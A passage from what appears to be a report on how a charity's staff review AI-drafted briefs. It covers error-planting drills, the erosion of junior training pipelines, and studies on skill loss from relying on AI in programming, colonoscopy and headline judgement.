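| Noticed a problem but didn't report it | When to hold a brief back |
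| Checked every statement but missed an omission | Listing what the brief needs before reading it |

The planted errors should be based on the charity's own mistakes, with some new kinds added each month. The setter must remove every planted error before the brief goes out, whether or not the reviewer found it. Reviewers should know that finding a planted error doesn't mean the rest of the brief is sound.

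This routine would take the team about five hours a month, three for the two reviewers and two for the setter. If a missed error causes ten hours of work, the routine has to prevent one every two months to save as much time as it takes. No study described here has tested it on written drafts.

Reviewers can't learn which standard to apply from planted errors, because whoever planted them has already decided what counts as wrong. They could practise choosing a standard by ranking two sound briefs that take different approaches, then asking the director which was more useful and why.

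### Where the next reviewers will come from

Analysts usually learn to judge briefs partly by writing them. Catalini and colleagues argue that people build expertise through routine work, so an employer that gives this work to AI also removes the training that produces future reviewers. They call this loss the "Missing Junior Loop".

Suppose an industry has 100 experienced reviewers, five of whom retire each year, and training a replacement takes five years. If employers stop hiring juniors today, the number stays at 100 for five years because people already in training replace those who retire. It then falls by five a year, reaching 75 ten years from now. If employers then started hiring at the old rate again, the decline would still continue for another five years.

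Employers may foresee a shortage of reviewers and still not hire juniors, because a competitor can hire them away after the employer has paid to train them. Catalini and colleagues add that experienced workers may also speed up their own replacement by recording what they know in a form that AI systems can learn from.

The same paper offers a counterargument: AI-generated practice could reveal people's talents sooner and train them faster. Ordinary junior work is often an inefficient way to learn to review. A junior analyst may wait months to discover that a figure was wrong, and may never see some of the most serious mistakes. A simulator could present 20 such mistakes in an afternoon and explain each one immediately.

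The airport results give this some support, since screeners improved most at finding bombs, which they almost never see at work. But the program could show them immediately whether they were right. The simulated customer suggested for job interviews could also help trainees practise asking what a brief is for. It would be harder to simulate recommending a ten-year plan and finding out whether it worked. Catalini and colleagues do not report how much time simulated practice would save.

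### Failing to learn a skill

Beginners who use AI may never learn what they need to know to review its work. In an experiment published by Anthropic in 2026, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and gave a randomly chosen half of them AI help. Those with AI weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the part of the quiz closest to review.

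Participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't measure how much the two groups would know after a year of work.

*ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) describes a study in which school pupils had a similar problem. In Taiwan, 153 pupils took a six-week programming course, and some used ChatGPT as a teaching assistant for the last three weeks. Those who did learned less than the others and were less confident in their ability. The researchers blamed unclear explanations, wrong answers and too much reliance on ChatGPT. Better models should explain more clearly and make fewer mistakes, but they could make it even more tempting to let the AI do the exercise.

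### Losing a skill

Experienced people face a different risk, which is that their skills may decline without use. Macnamara argues that relying on AI can weaken people's unaided performance, including their ability to catch the AI's errors.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

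The result is worrying, but the doctors examined different patients in the two periods, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second, so the fall could reflect a heavier workload. The doctors might also have kept the skill but got used to waiting for the AI to point something out. In that case a few weeks without it could restore their performance, though Budzyń and colleagues didn't test this.

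Relying on AI may also weaken everyday judgement. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes an MIT study in which 67 people judged whether news-style headlines and images were real. They were 21% more likely to be right with AI help, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new images had dropped by 15.3%. MIT Media Lab suggests that systems that guide people's reasoning may be better for learning than systems that only give answers.

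A team can check whether reviewers have lost a skill by occasionally asking them to work without AI and comparing the results with their earlier ones. This won't work for beginners, who have no earlier results. They need to do some of the work themselves before AI takes it over.

### Are employers hiring fewer juniors?

In a 2025 study of US payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The falls were concentrated in jobs where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, and they remained after the researchers adjusted for changes that affected whole firms.

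This fits the first step of the missing-junior argument. But AI may not have caused the whole fall, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates then rose. A shortage of reviewers would take years to appear, so this evidence can't show one. Some firms, including Shopify and Cloudflare, have instead made their internship programmes much larger.

Hiring figures don't measure what juniors learn on the job. If AI writes all their drafts, they may get no more practice than if the firm hadn't hired them. At the charity, a new analyst could work out the cost of two of the eleven homes by hand before opening the AI's brief, and then explain every difference. Shen and Tamkin's results give some reason to think this would help, but no study described here has followed such trainees until they became reviewers.
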